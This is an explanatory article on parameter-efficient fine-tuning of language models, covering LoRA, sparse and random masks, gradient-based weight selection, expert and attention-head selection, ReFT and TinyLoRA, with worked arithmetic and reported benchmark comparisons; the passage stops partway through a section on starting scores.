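# Modular and Sparse Fine-Tuning for Personalising and Controlling Language Models

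## What do modular and sparse methods change about fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to fit the model to a particular job, such as answering a company's customers, writing in one person's style or refusing certain requests. Full fine-tuning can change every number inside the model. Modular and sparse methods train only a small add-on kept beside the model, a small set of chosen numbers within it, or one of its internal parts. The best known of these methods is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) call the de facto standard for low-cost fine-tuning in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*.

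Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because firms want cheaper AI that they can customise. Training only a small part of a model lowers the cost of customising it. The effects of that training might also stay small, and someone might be able to remove them later. The arithmetic below establishes the savings, but it takes experiments to show whether the effects can be limited and removed.

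### Weights, layers and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this using weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Most weights are stored in large tables called matrices. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and multiplies it by one matrix after another.

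Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers with two parts each. The attention part mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information about a noun from the previous sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector separately. Li and colleagues count six matrices per layer in GPT-3: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, and two in the MLP. Anyone who fine-tunes only part of a model has to choose which of these matrices to change.

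A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one such model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each containing 128 routed experts of just under 10 million weights. The router picks six of these experts per token, and one larger shared expert always runs. About 3.3 billion of the model's 31.7 billion weights are active for each token. The biggest open models use an even smaller share of their weights per token. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 1.6 trillion weights with 49 billion active. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists Inkling, which its makers intend for fine-tuning, at 975 billion weights with 41 billion active.

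This design saves computation but not memory, because all the experts must stay loaded (*Tying the Loop*, 2026). The basic design doesn't tie each expert to one ability, even though an expert looks like a natural unit to train or remove by itself. The router assigns tokens to experts, and its choices need not match human subject headings such as "chemistry."

### How training changes the weights

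*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines released models, most of which went through three stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of each token in example answers that developers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Text is called on-policy if the current model produced it, so the example answers in supervised fine-tuning are usually not on-policy. "Base model" here means whatever trained model an adaptation starts from, even if it has already been through all three stages.

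Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning update a model's weights in much the same way. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from what the trainer wants. The training program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly. A method that limits which weights may change can therefore work with either kind of training.

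### What full fine-tuning costs

Training keeps several numbers in memory for every weight. The usual estimate goes back to *ZeRO* (2019) and assumes Adam, a common optimizer, with most of the calculation in 16-bit precision. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy that keeps training stable, and 8 for two running averages that Adam maintains. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need more than 25 terabytes.

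Memory use in real runs departs from the rule. *Super-Tuning* (Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik, 2026) reports a full fine-tuning run of Meta's Llama-3-8B that peaked at 77.9 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The peak was this low partly because the run stored Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32, though they still took almost 30 GiB.

Each fully fine-tuned model must also be stored in full. The fully fine-tuned Llama took up 15 GiB on disk, and every further variant would need another 15 GiB, however little it differed from the base model. This hardly matters for a company with one product, but a service with a million users, each with their own version, would need roughly 16 petabytes.

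### The LoRA formula

In 2021 Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W as it was and learning a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices, r is the rank (their shared narrow dimension), and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W is 4096 by 4096 and r is 8. Then A is 8 by 4096 and B is 4096 by 8. When a token's vector arrives, A reduces its 4096 numbers to 8, B expands those 8 back to 4096, and the model adds the scaled result to W's output. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until training changes B.

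For a matrix with c rows and b columns, LoRA at rank r trains r(c + b) numbers instead of cb. The 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 weights. The original method adapted only the query and value matrices. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers means training 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 8 MB, so the service with a million users would need about 8 terabytes for its adapters, plus one copy of the base model.

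LoRA saves memory because only A and B need gradients and optimizer averages. The frozen weights must still be held in memory, and the forward and backward passes still run through them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The weights alone occupy 350 GB at two bytes each, so LoRA removed most of the overhead beyond storing the model itself. The saved file shrank far more, from 350 GB to 35 MB.

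After training, an operator can either keep A and B separate from W or merge them into it. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) notes that keeping them separate lets one server hold many adapters over a single base model and handle requests for all of them in the same batch. Merging means computing W' once and storing it in place of W, which removes the extra multiplications. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (Bhardwaj, Pandey et al., 2024) reports that keeping the parts separate adds a delay of up to 30%, which is serious on a phone. An operator who keeps the adapter file can undo the merge by subtracting (α/r)BA from W', which recovers W up to rounding.

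### Low-rank is not sparse, and neither means modular

People often confuse these three words because all of them suggest "small". A 4 by 4 matrix is enough to show how the first two differ. The two tables below each show an update, meaning the amounts that training adds to the original weights.

```
Low-rank, not sparse        Sparse, not low-rank

 1   1   2   5               3   0   0   0
 2   2   4  10               0   1   0   0
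 3   3   6  15               0   0   2   0
 4   4   8  20               0   0   0   5
```

The left-hand update is the product of a column (1, 2, 3, 4) and a row (1, 1, 2, 5), so eight numbers determine the change to all 16 weights. Its rank is 1 because every row is a multiple of the same row. The right-hand update changes only four weights, but no row is a combination of the others, so its rank is 4, the maximum for a 4 by 4 matrix. Low rank restricts the pattern of a change, while sparsity restricts how many weights change. An update can also be both low-rank and sparse, as when training changes a single weight.

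As Ilin and colleagues describe them, LoRA limits the rank of the update to at most r, while sparse adaptation lets at most a fraction p of the update's entries be nonzero. Sparse adaptation usually fixes those entries in advance with a mask, a list of the weights that training may change. Rules for choosing the mask range from random selection to gradient scores. The trainer then stores the new values and their positions.

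A sparse adapter has to store the positions of its trained weights as well as their values. With the same budget of 21 million trained parameters on Llama-3-8B, Ilin and colleagues saved a LoRA adapter of 80 MiB and a sparse one of 160 MiB, half of it indices. But LoRA used more memory at its peak, 54.9 GiB compared with 46.2 GiB for their sparse method. Another sparse method with the same budget peaked at 78.5 GiB, slightly above full fine-tuning, because it needs the gradients of all the weights to choose which ones to train. The number of trained parameters doesn't determine speed either. The sparse code in these tests still computed a full-sized gradient matrix before selecting the entries it needed, and it ran about 10% faster than LoRA in short profiling runs on one graphics processor.

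Sparsity does have a clear advantage when someone swaps adapters on a small device. Merging a LoRA adapter rewrites the whole matrix, while the sparse adapters of Bhardwaj and colleagues overwrite 1 to 2% of the weights. Loading these sparse adapters on an ordinary processor was 5 to 16 times faster than merging LoRA. One of their masks includes the matrix's diagonal, as in the right-hand table above, to give the update a high rank.

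The distinction also appears in ordinary training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from DeepSeek before and after reinforcement learning that didn't restrict which weights could change. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. 68.5% of the weights were unchanged, yet the updates had on average 99.4% of the maximum possible rank. The updates were sparse, but the model itself was no sparser than before.

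"Modular" describes whether a part can be separated from the rest. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes modules as units that developers can update locally, and add or remove, without affecting the other parameters. A LoRA adapter in its own file meets that description. If developers merge two adapters into the same matrix and delete the files, the combined update is still low-rank, but it is no longer modular because nobody can tell from the sum which part came from which adapter. The DeepSeek update was fairly sparse, but nobody could remove it without a copy of the earlier weights. Two sparse updates may also change the same weight. A module need not be small or simple. An entire expert with 10 million freely trained weights is a module, and so is a second copy of the whole model.

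Pfeiffer and colleagues define modularity more strictly, as a correspondence between the parts of a system and the functions they perform, and this sense matters more for control. Storing an adapter separately does not create that correspondence. An active LoRA adapter adds its correction to the vector of every token, whatever the subject, so an adapter trained on someone's emails may also alter how the model does arithmetic. Whether the effect is noticeable has to be measured.

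### Two uses and four tests

Personalisation means fitting a model's output to one user's preferences, style or history. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fitting a model to an individual from fitting it to a persona shared by many users or to the preferences of the general public. Fitting to an individual is the most fine-grained of these and needs enough data from each person. It is also where small modules look most attractive, because keeping a full copy of a large model for each customer would be too expensive.

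Capability control means adding, weakening or removing one ability while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, a developer might want to add a programming language or remove detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Precision matters far more than storage for this purpose.

Both uses can be tested for how much the model learns, how much it forgets, and whether the change stays where its makers intended. The natural comparison for learning is full fine-tuning on the same data, which LoRA matches in some conditions but not others. To measure forgetting, researchers rerun tests of older abilities after the training and compare the scores. To check whether the change stays where intended, they use prompts unrelated to the training data. This differs from testing for forgetting, because a model can keep all its old skills and still pick up an unintended habit.

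The remaining test is whether the change can be undone, which is desirable in some uses and not in others. A customer who leaves a service should be able to have their module deleted and the base model restored, and storing the adapter separately makes that easy. A developer who has removed knowledge of pathogens from a model wants the removal to be hard to reverse. If a short run of fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the removal training may only have hidden it.

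## How do the methods choose which parameters to train?

LoRA requires little selection because a developer picks some matrices and the product BA adjusts every entry in them. Sparse methods have to pick individual weights out of billions, and modular methods have to pick attention heads, experts or layers. There are too many combinations to try them all, so most methods score each candidate and train the highest-scoring ones.

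Scoring also takes memory, so the table includes what each rule has to store.

| Rule | What the score measures | When, and on which data | What selection must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | Nothing | Before training, no data | The positions drawn |
| Lottery ticket | How far each weight moved | After a full fine-tuning run on the task | Everything full fine-tuning stores, plus the original weights |
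| Gradient score | Size of the gradient, sometimes combined with the weight | Usually before training, on about 1,000 task examples | One score per weight until the ranking is done |
| SpIEL | Movement of trained weights, gradients of frozen ones | Repeatedly during training, on the current batches | Positions, changes and a shortlist of candidates |
| Expert selection | How much the router uses each expert | Before training, on a sample of task data | One running total per expert |
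| ReFT | No score per weight; developers compare layers and token positions | In trial runs, on held-out task data | The settings and a few small matrices |
| Head selection | How much each attention head's matrices shifted | After a 20-step trial run on 100 examples | A trial copy of the model and one score per head |

### Random masks

Random masking picks the weights to train with only a biased coin flip for each one. Researchers long used it as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, showed that it does much better with a larger learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They fine-tuned OPT models, an older open family from Meta, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. On the 13-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning averaged 75.8 points and LoRA 75.9. A random mask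 covering 0.01% of the weights averaged 76.1, and one covering 0.001%, or about 130,000 weights, averaged 75.2.

The sparsest masks needed learning rates as high as 0.1, rates at which the other methods diverged. Xu and Zhang found that when few weights are trained, the slope of the loss changes more slowly, so a large step is less likely to overshoot. They also found that the trained weights have to change more to fit the task, and small steps don't change them enough before training ends.

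The 0.001% mask fell well behind full fine-tuning when Xu and Zhang used more training data. Trained on the whole training set of a reading-comprehension task, a 1.3-billion-weight model scored 72.2% with this mask, compared with 80.1% with the 0.1% mask and 81.2% with full fine-tuning.

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) tested random selection on newer models with about 2 and 7 billion weights. For each chosen weight, the method stores a row number, a column number and the change, at 16 bits each. Rios and colleagues calculated that, with 16-bit numbers throughout, training a random 1% of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14.8 GB of memory for weights, positions, gradients and optimizer values, compared with 56 GB for full fine-tuning. On the larger instruction-tuned model, with about 0.05% of the weights trained, random selection beat LoRA on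 five of seven language-understanding tasks, and the scores never differed by more than 1.4 points. On the smaller model, it beat LoRA on three of the seven. They concluded that the number of independent trained parameters matters more than how a method arranges them.

Their tests were all classification tasks, and some left little room for methods to differ. On film reviews, the 7-billion-weight base model reached 94.9% with only a new output layer trained, which turns the model's last vector into "positive" or "negative". Full fine-tuning reached 97.4% and the sparsest random mask 97.3%. The sparse runs also trained that output layer in full, so training the randomly chosen weights added only about 2.4 points.

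### From trial runs to gradients

The lottery-ticket method of 2022 chooses weights by how much they change during fine-tuning, rather than at random. Its name comes from the hypothesis that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task alone. According to Ansell, Vulić and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models*, the trainer runs full fine-tuning once, notes which weights changed most, returns the model to its starting values and then trains only those weights. The resulting file is small, but the first run needs all the memory of full fine-tuning.

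Using gradients to predict which weights to train takes less compute. Suppose a model has six weights, and a batch of task examples gives the gradients below. Each weight's score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.40 | **0.200** |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.90 | **0.090** |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
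| 5 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.060 |

Weights 2 and 3 score highest, so the mask contains those two. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each of them. At a learning rate of 0.1, weight 2 goes from −0.50 to −0.54 and weight 3 from 0.10 to 0.19, and the other four don't change. The saved file holds the two positions and their changes, −0.04 and +0.09.

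For a small step, the loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the trained weights. Here the reduction is 0.1 × (0.16 + 0.81) = 0.097, about 70% of the 0.138 from training all six weights. Ranking by gradient alone would have picked weights 3 and 4 and given 85% of the full reduction. Ranking by the size of the weight would have picked weights 1 and 6 and given less than 1%.

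The plain gradient does better because fine-tuning adjusts weights, and the gradient directly measures how a small adjustment would change the loss. Gradient times weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Researchers devised that score for pruning, which deletes weights from a network. However, the gradient only measures the effect of a small change at the starting point, and a real fine-tuning run takes thousands of steps.

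In *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models* (2024, published at ACL 2025), Liu, Thomas and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of such scores. They tested eight "salience metrics", or formulas for how much a weight matters, and with each one trained as many parameters as LoRA does. Scoring used 1,024 examples and, on the two tasks they timed, took less than 1% of the time of one pass through the training data.

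The simple gradient performed best overall. On a 350-million-weight OPT model, it averaged 88.45 across six language-understanding tasks, compared with 87.60 for gradient times weight and 77.01 for the size of the weight. LoRA averaged 88.32, so the gradient's lead over LoRA was smaller than the typical variation between LoRA runs. The gap was much larger for a 2-billion-weight Gemma model trained on mathematics. The model solved 21.1% of grade-school problems before training, 34.0% after LoRA and 43.7% after gradient-selected sparse training, averaged over two ways of marking the answers.

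That ten-point gap is somewhat uncertain because Liu and colleagues repeated their runs only for the small models. A more complicated score based on second derivatives did almost as well on the mathematics problems (43.6%) but came second to last in a test of general knowledge, where all eight scoring methods finished within two points of each other. The study is good evidence for using the gradient over more elaborate formulas, but it doesn't establish how much scoring improves on random selection, because none of the eight methods was a random mask.

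The choice of data can matter as much as the formula. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* (Wan and Zhao, 2026) measures each weight's average gradient size on general text and freezes the highest-scoring weights, so that fine-tuning changes only weights that matter less for general ability. *GEM* (Kang, Kim and colleagues) divides the gradient by the weight, because the same change alters a small weight proportionally more. In the six-weight example, it would select weights 4 and 5. Three reasonable formulas thus give three different pairs from the same six weights, so it is hard to call weights "important" without saying what they are important for.

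In *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) first train the model briefly on 5% of the data. They then score each weight by multiplying its gradient on the training data by its gradient on held-out examples. A positive product means that a training step on that weight should also lower the held-out loss, which includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. After correcting the scores for curvature, they return to the original model and train only the 5% of weights with the highest scores. Scoring requires storing several numbers for every weight in the model.

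In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on programming examples and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. Their sparse method solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 44.7% for full fine-tuning and between 42.3% and 43.5% for four other recent sparse methods. A Fisher mask, which ranks weights by their squared gradients, reached 42.9%. Restricting the update mainly helped the model keep its other abilities. Its average score on four unrelated benchmarks fell from 50.9 to 49.8 with their mask and to 45.2 with full fine-tuning.

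### Dropping and regrowing weights

A mask fixed before training cannot respond to what happens during training. SpIEL, the method that Ansell and colleagues introduced, revises the mask as it goes:

1. Pick positions at random and record a change of zero for each.
2. Train those weights for a while, then average the gradients of a shortlist of frozen weights over several batches.
3. Drop the trained weights that have moved least, and return them to their original values.
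4. Add the same number of frozen weights, taking those with the largest average gradients, and go back to step 2.

The first revision replaces the whole random selection. Later revisions replace progressively fewer weights until the mask stops changing. The program computes the full gradient for one matrix at a time, copies the entries it needs and discards the rest, so it never stores gradients for the whole model at once.

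Ansell and colleagues tested SpIEL on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with a large set of instruction examples. SpIEL scored 51.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while LoRA and full fine-tuning both scored 51.3%. On grade-school mathematics, SpIEL scored 23.0%, LoRA 22.0% and full fine-tuning 34.5%, although the fully fine-tuned model had trained on texts up to four times as long. SpIEL normally needed 34 GB of memory and LoRA 40 GB, but when both recomputed intermediate results to save memory, SpIEL needed 20 GB and LoRA 18 GB.

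Liu and colleagues also tried revising their gradient mask every 1,000 steps. The average score rose from 87.4 to 88.3 on BERT, a small older model, but fell from 88.5 to 86.1 on the 350-million-weight OPT. They recommend fixed masks, which also need less computation. But the poor OPT result may come from the way they revised the mask. Their scheme restarted Adam's running averages at each revision and kept the changes already made to weights that were dropped from the mask. SpIEL undoes those changes and gives newly selected weights suitable starting averages.

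### Experts and hidden states

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router already provides something like a score, because its choices show which experts process which tokens. Researchers at DeepSeek used this in 2024 for expert-specialised fine-tuning. The method runs a sample of the task data through the model and records, for each expert, either the share of tokens it receives or the average weight the router gives it. In each layer, it selects the most-used experts until they account for a preset share of the total. It then trains only those experts and freezes the rest of the model, including the router.

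Selecting experts this way needs no gradients and very little storage, but the selected experts can contain many weights. Choosing ten experts in each mixture-of-experts layer of the 31.7-billion-weight model described earlier would mean training nearly 2.3 billion weights, far more than in a typical LoRA adapter. A heavily used expert also may not be specific to the task, since one that processes common words or punctuation could rank high for every task.

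Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, goes the other way and changes no weights at all. Researchers at Stanford introduced it in 2024. It edits hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Their main version replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W each have r rows, where r is small, and b is a list of r numbers. The rows of R are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Rh gives r numbers from the hidden state h, Wh + b gives their new values, and multiplying the difference by Rᵀ gives the change to add to h. Multiplying the new vector by R then gives exactly Wh + b, and the part of h perpendicular to the rows of R doesn't change. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and r = 4, one edit needs 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 trained numbers.

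Developers have to choose which layers to edit and at which tokens, for example the first and last few tokens of the prompt. No formula ranks these options, so developers try several settings and compare the results on held-out examples. Because the edit applies only at certain tokens, they can't merge it into a weight matrix as they can with a LoRA update.

### Training a tenth of the attention heads

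Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have their own slices of the query, key and value matrices. *From Parameters to Data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes P2D, which trains about 10% of these heads and freezes the rest, along with every MLP layer.

P2D begins with a trial run of full fine-tuning for 20 steps on 100 examples. Before and after the trial, it multiplies each attention head's query, key and value matrices together and turns the entries of the product into a probability distribution. Each head's score is the distance between its two distributions. The trial model is too weak to use for the task, scoring about 18% on grade-school mathematics, and is used only to identify which heads have begun to change. Training then restarts from the original model.

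Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and task, with every method using the full training data. LoFiT, which is related to ReFT, selects attention heads and edits their outputs.

| What training changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.93 |
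| A random 10% of heads | 46.64 |
| Head outputs (LoFiT) | 53.31 |
| LoRA adapter | 54.25 |
| All weights | 54.70 |
| The selected 10% of heads | 56.22 |

The selected heads beat full fine-tuning by 1.5 points with most of the model frozen. P2D can also use these heads to pick training examples. With only 10% of the data, its average score fell to 51.87, with the largest drop on the biomedical task. In this setting, selection and training together took about a third as long as full fine-tuning on mathematics. The paper's headline gain of 8.3 points is relative to training all weights on a different 10% of the data, chosen by an earlier selection method. When full fine-tuning used the same examples as P2D, the selected heads led by only 1.3 points.

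To test forgetting, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 10% of a collection of general chats. Its MMLU score fell from 74.2 to 56.3 after full fine-tuning, to 63.1 after LoRA and to 67.5 after P2D. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 88.1 to 61.9, 71.6 and 78.2 respectively. Chen and colleagues attribute P2D's smaller losses to the frozen MLP layers, which they believe hold most of the model's knowledge. But a method that learned less from the chats would also forget less, and these two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

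### Does a capability sit in particular weights?

Random weights did about as well as LoRA in tests by Xu and Zhang and by Rios and colleagues, while random heads did far worse than LoRA in the P2D tests. One likely reason is that even a very sparse random mask includes weights in matrices throughout the model, whereas a random tenth of the heads leaves most of every attention layer untrained. The P2D tasks were also harder, because the model had to write out solutions and summaries rather than choose a label. Learning rates may contribute too, since a random selection can look poor only because its training steps are too small.

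Training with random masks succeeded in these experiments, which rules out a strong version of the claim that capabilities are located in specific weights. If a model could learn a task only by changing one particular set of 10,000 weights, a random mask covering 0.01% of the model would include, on average, only one of them, and training would fail.

The base model may well still keep an ability in one place, even if many other weights can influence how the model uses it. To learn to label film reviews, the model may only need to connect knowledge it already has to a new answer, and almost any scattered set of weights could do that. The OPT experiments also gave the model little to learn. A thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while even the sparsest mask on the largest model left about 130,000 parameters trainable.

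So a selected mask working is weak evidence that the skill is located in those weights. The mask should at least beat a random one that has the same number of weights in each matrix and a learning rate tuned for it. A second test is to freeze the selected weights and train all the others. If the model learns just as well, the selected weights were a convenient place to make the change, but others would have worked too.

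The P2D results are only partial evidence that the method finds task-specific heads. In trial runs with different random seeds, about 91% of the selected heads were the same, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so training reliably shifts the same heads first. But Chen and colleagues define a task-specific head as one whose removal hurts the task most, while their score measures how much a head changes during training. A head can change a lot because its gradients are large, even if the model can do the task without it. This distinction matters most to a developer who wants to remove an ability. If training can reach the same behaviour through many different sets of weights, disabling one set may leave the others available.

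## When does a small update learn as well as full fine-tuning?

LoRA's results are mixed in the comparisons so far. It nearly matched full fine-tuning in the P2D tests but did much worse on grade-school mathematics with Llama 2. When LoRA does worse, the adapter may be too small for the data, or the researchers may have trained it with poor settings. Testing only one rank and one learning rate isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

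In September 2025 Schulman, at Thinking Machines, tested low-rank updates against full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. He varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every configuration, to compare each method at its best. For supervised fine-tuning, he trained the models for one pass through either Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers, or part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning.

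He measured log loss instead of the share of correct answers. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Log loss falls even when an improvement is too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the curves are smooth enough to compare. It doesn't measure whether people would find the answers more useful.

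### Rank and the amount of data

The loss fell along nearly the same curve for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then their loss kept falling but more slowly. The slowdown came sooner at lower ranks, and Schulman interprets it as the adapter running out of capacity. Even at high rank, the match wasn't exact. On a model with 1 billion weights, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

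The size of a "small" update depends heavily on the adapter's rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter on every matrix has about 3 million parameters, while a rank-256 adapter has 700 million, nearly 9% as many as the model itself. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing Schulman's work recommends rank 256 for supervised datasets of ordinary size. Too low a rank for the data could explain why, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), LoRA at the usual low ranks fell well behind full fine-tuning on datasets of up to about 20 billion tokens.

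### Three settings that can make LoRA look worse

LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A researcher who uses the same rate for both will probably train the adapter too slowly and may then blame the poor result on its rank.

The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, partly because of the 1/r in LoRA's formula. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each a column of B times a row of A, so (α/r)BA is α times the average of those terms. At the first training step, every term has the same expected change, so their average does too, whatever the rank, and training starts at the same speed.

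Batch size, the number of examples the trainer averages over before each adjustment, also mattered. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Schulman suspects this happens because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, B and A. Each matrix's gradient depends on the other's current value, so training them follows a different path from training W directly. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so developers can usually avoid this problem.

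Developers also have to choose which matrices to adapt. Many projects have followed the original LoRA method and adapted only the attention matrices. In Schulman's tests, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone (250 million parameters) did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP alone (240 million). Adding attention to the MLP adapter did not improve it further. He found the same pattern in reinforcement learning and in a mixture-of-experts model, where he gave every expert its own small adapter.

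Schulman's result is a good reason not to put LoRA on attention alone, but it doesn't show that attention is a poor place to train. In P2D, training only selected attention heads beat LoRA. The two results seem to conflict, but P2D trained the weights of those heads freely, while Schulman added a low-rank correction to attention throughout the model. The measures also differ, and a model can answer more questions correctly without predicting the example answers much better.

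### One bit per answer

In Schulman's reinforcement learning experiments, even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise, and it did so over a wider range of learning rates. He trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the trainer compared each answer's right-or-wrong reward with the group's average.

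A larger run on Qwen3-8B gave the same result, including on competition problems outside the training data. With both methods, the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and backtrack. Hugging Face repeated Schulman's comparison on a different model with 3 billion weights, and rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in average reward over 500 steps.

Schulman had expected this from a simple argument about information. Like a yes-or-no label, a mark of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit. If the model solves a share p of the problems, the average information in a mark is

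H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its marks carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers, and Schulman predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result too.

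Supervised fine-tuning provides far more information than reinforcement learning, because the model has to predict every token of an example answer, but much of that information is irrelevant to the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an example solution isn't labelled to separate the useful reasoning from the writer's habits of phrasing, so supervised training pushes the model to reproduce both. In reinforcement learning, features that help the model get the answer right repeatedly coincide with high rewards, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out over many samples.

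The argument gives an upper limit on how much an adapter must store, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right values. A bigger adapter isn't always safer, either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that when LoRA's rank was raised past a threshold, reinforcement learning collapsed at moderate batch sizes and did not recover. Schulman's runs at different ranks progressed almost identically when he chose the best learning rate for each, so the collapse may depend on the training settings.

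### Training 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues asked how much smaller an update could get. Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of numbers, so they devised TinyLoRA:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The singular value decomposition of W splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. TinyLoRA keeps the r strongest pairs, usually two, with their input directions in V, their output directions in U and their strengths in Σ. Each P is a fixed r by r matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ.

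Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 4, there is one multiplier, v = 0.1, and P has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8). Before training, W turns one unit along the first input direction into 10 units along the first output direction. For the same input, the update adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 units along the first output direction and 4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12 along the second. Training v, the only trained number, therefore changes how strongly the matrix uses and mixes its existing strongest directions, but can't add new ones.

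Several matrices can share the same multiplier. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices to adapt, so with 13 trained multipliers, about 15 matrices share each one. At 16 bits each, the 13 multipliers take up 26 bytes.

Those 26 bytes work only with the base model and exactly the same U, V and random matrices. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found that different graphics processors can return singular vectors with opposite signs, which changes what the trained numbers mean. So they stored the singular vectors with each adapter.

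Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from a reported 76% to 91% when it trained only 13 parameters, and to 95% when it trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged three runs, so an unlucky learning rate or run probably doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

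The one-bit argument can't explain why so few numbers were enough. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each produce 90,000 marks, which could carry up to 90,000 bits, but thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. Training must have needed a tiny fraction of the available information, most likely because the model was already close to the rewarded behaviour.

### How the starting score affects the gain

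Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems from MATH, and in their table for those runs, the same Qwen model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training. (That table lists 76.0% as the starting score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights.) Kulkarni and colleagues measured an even higher starting score.

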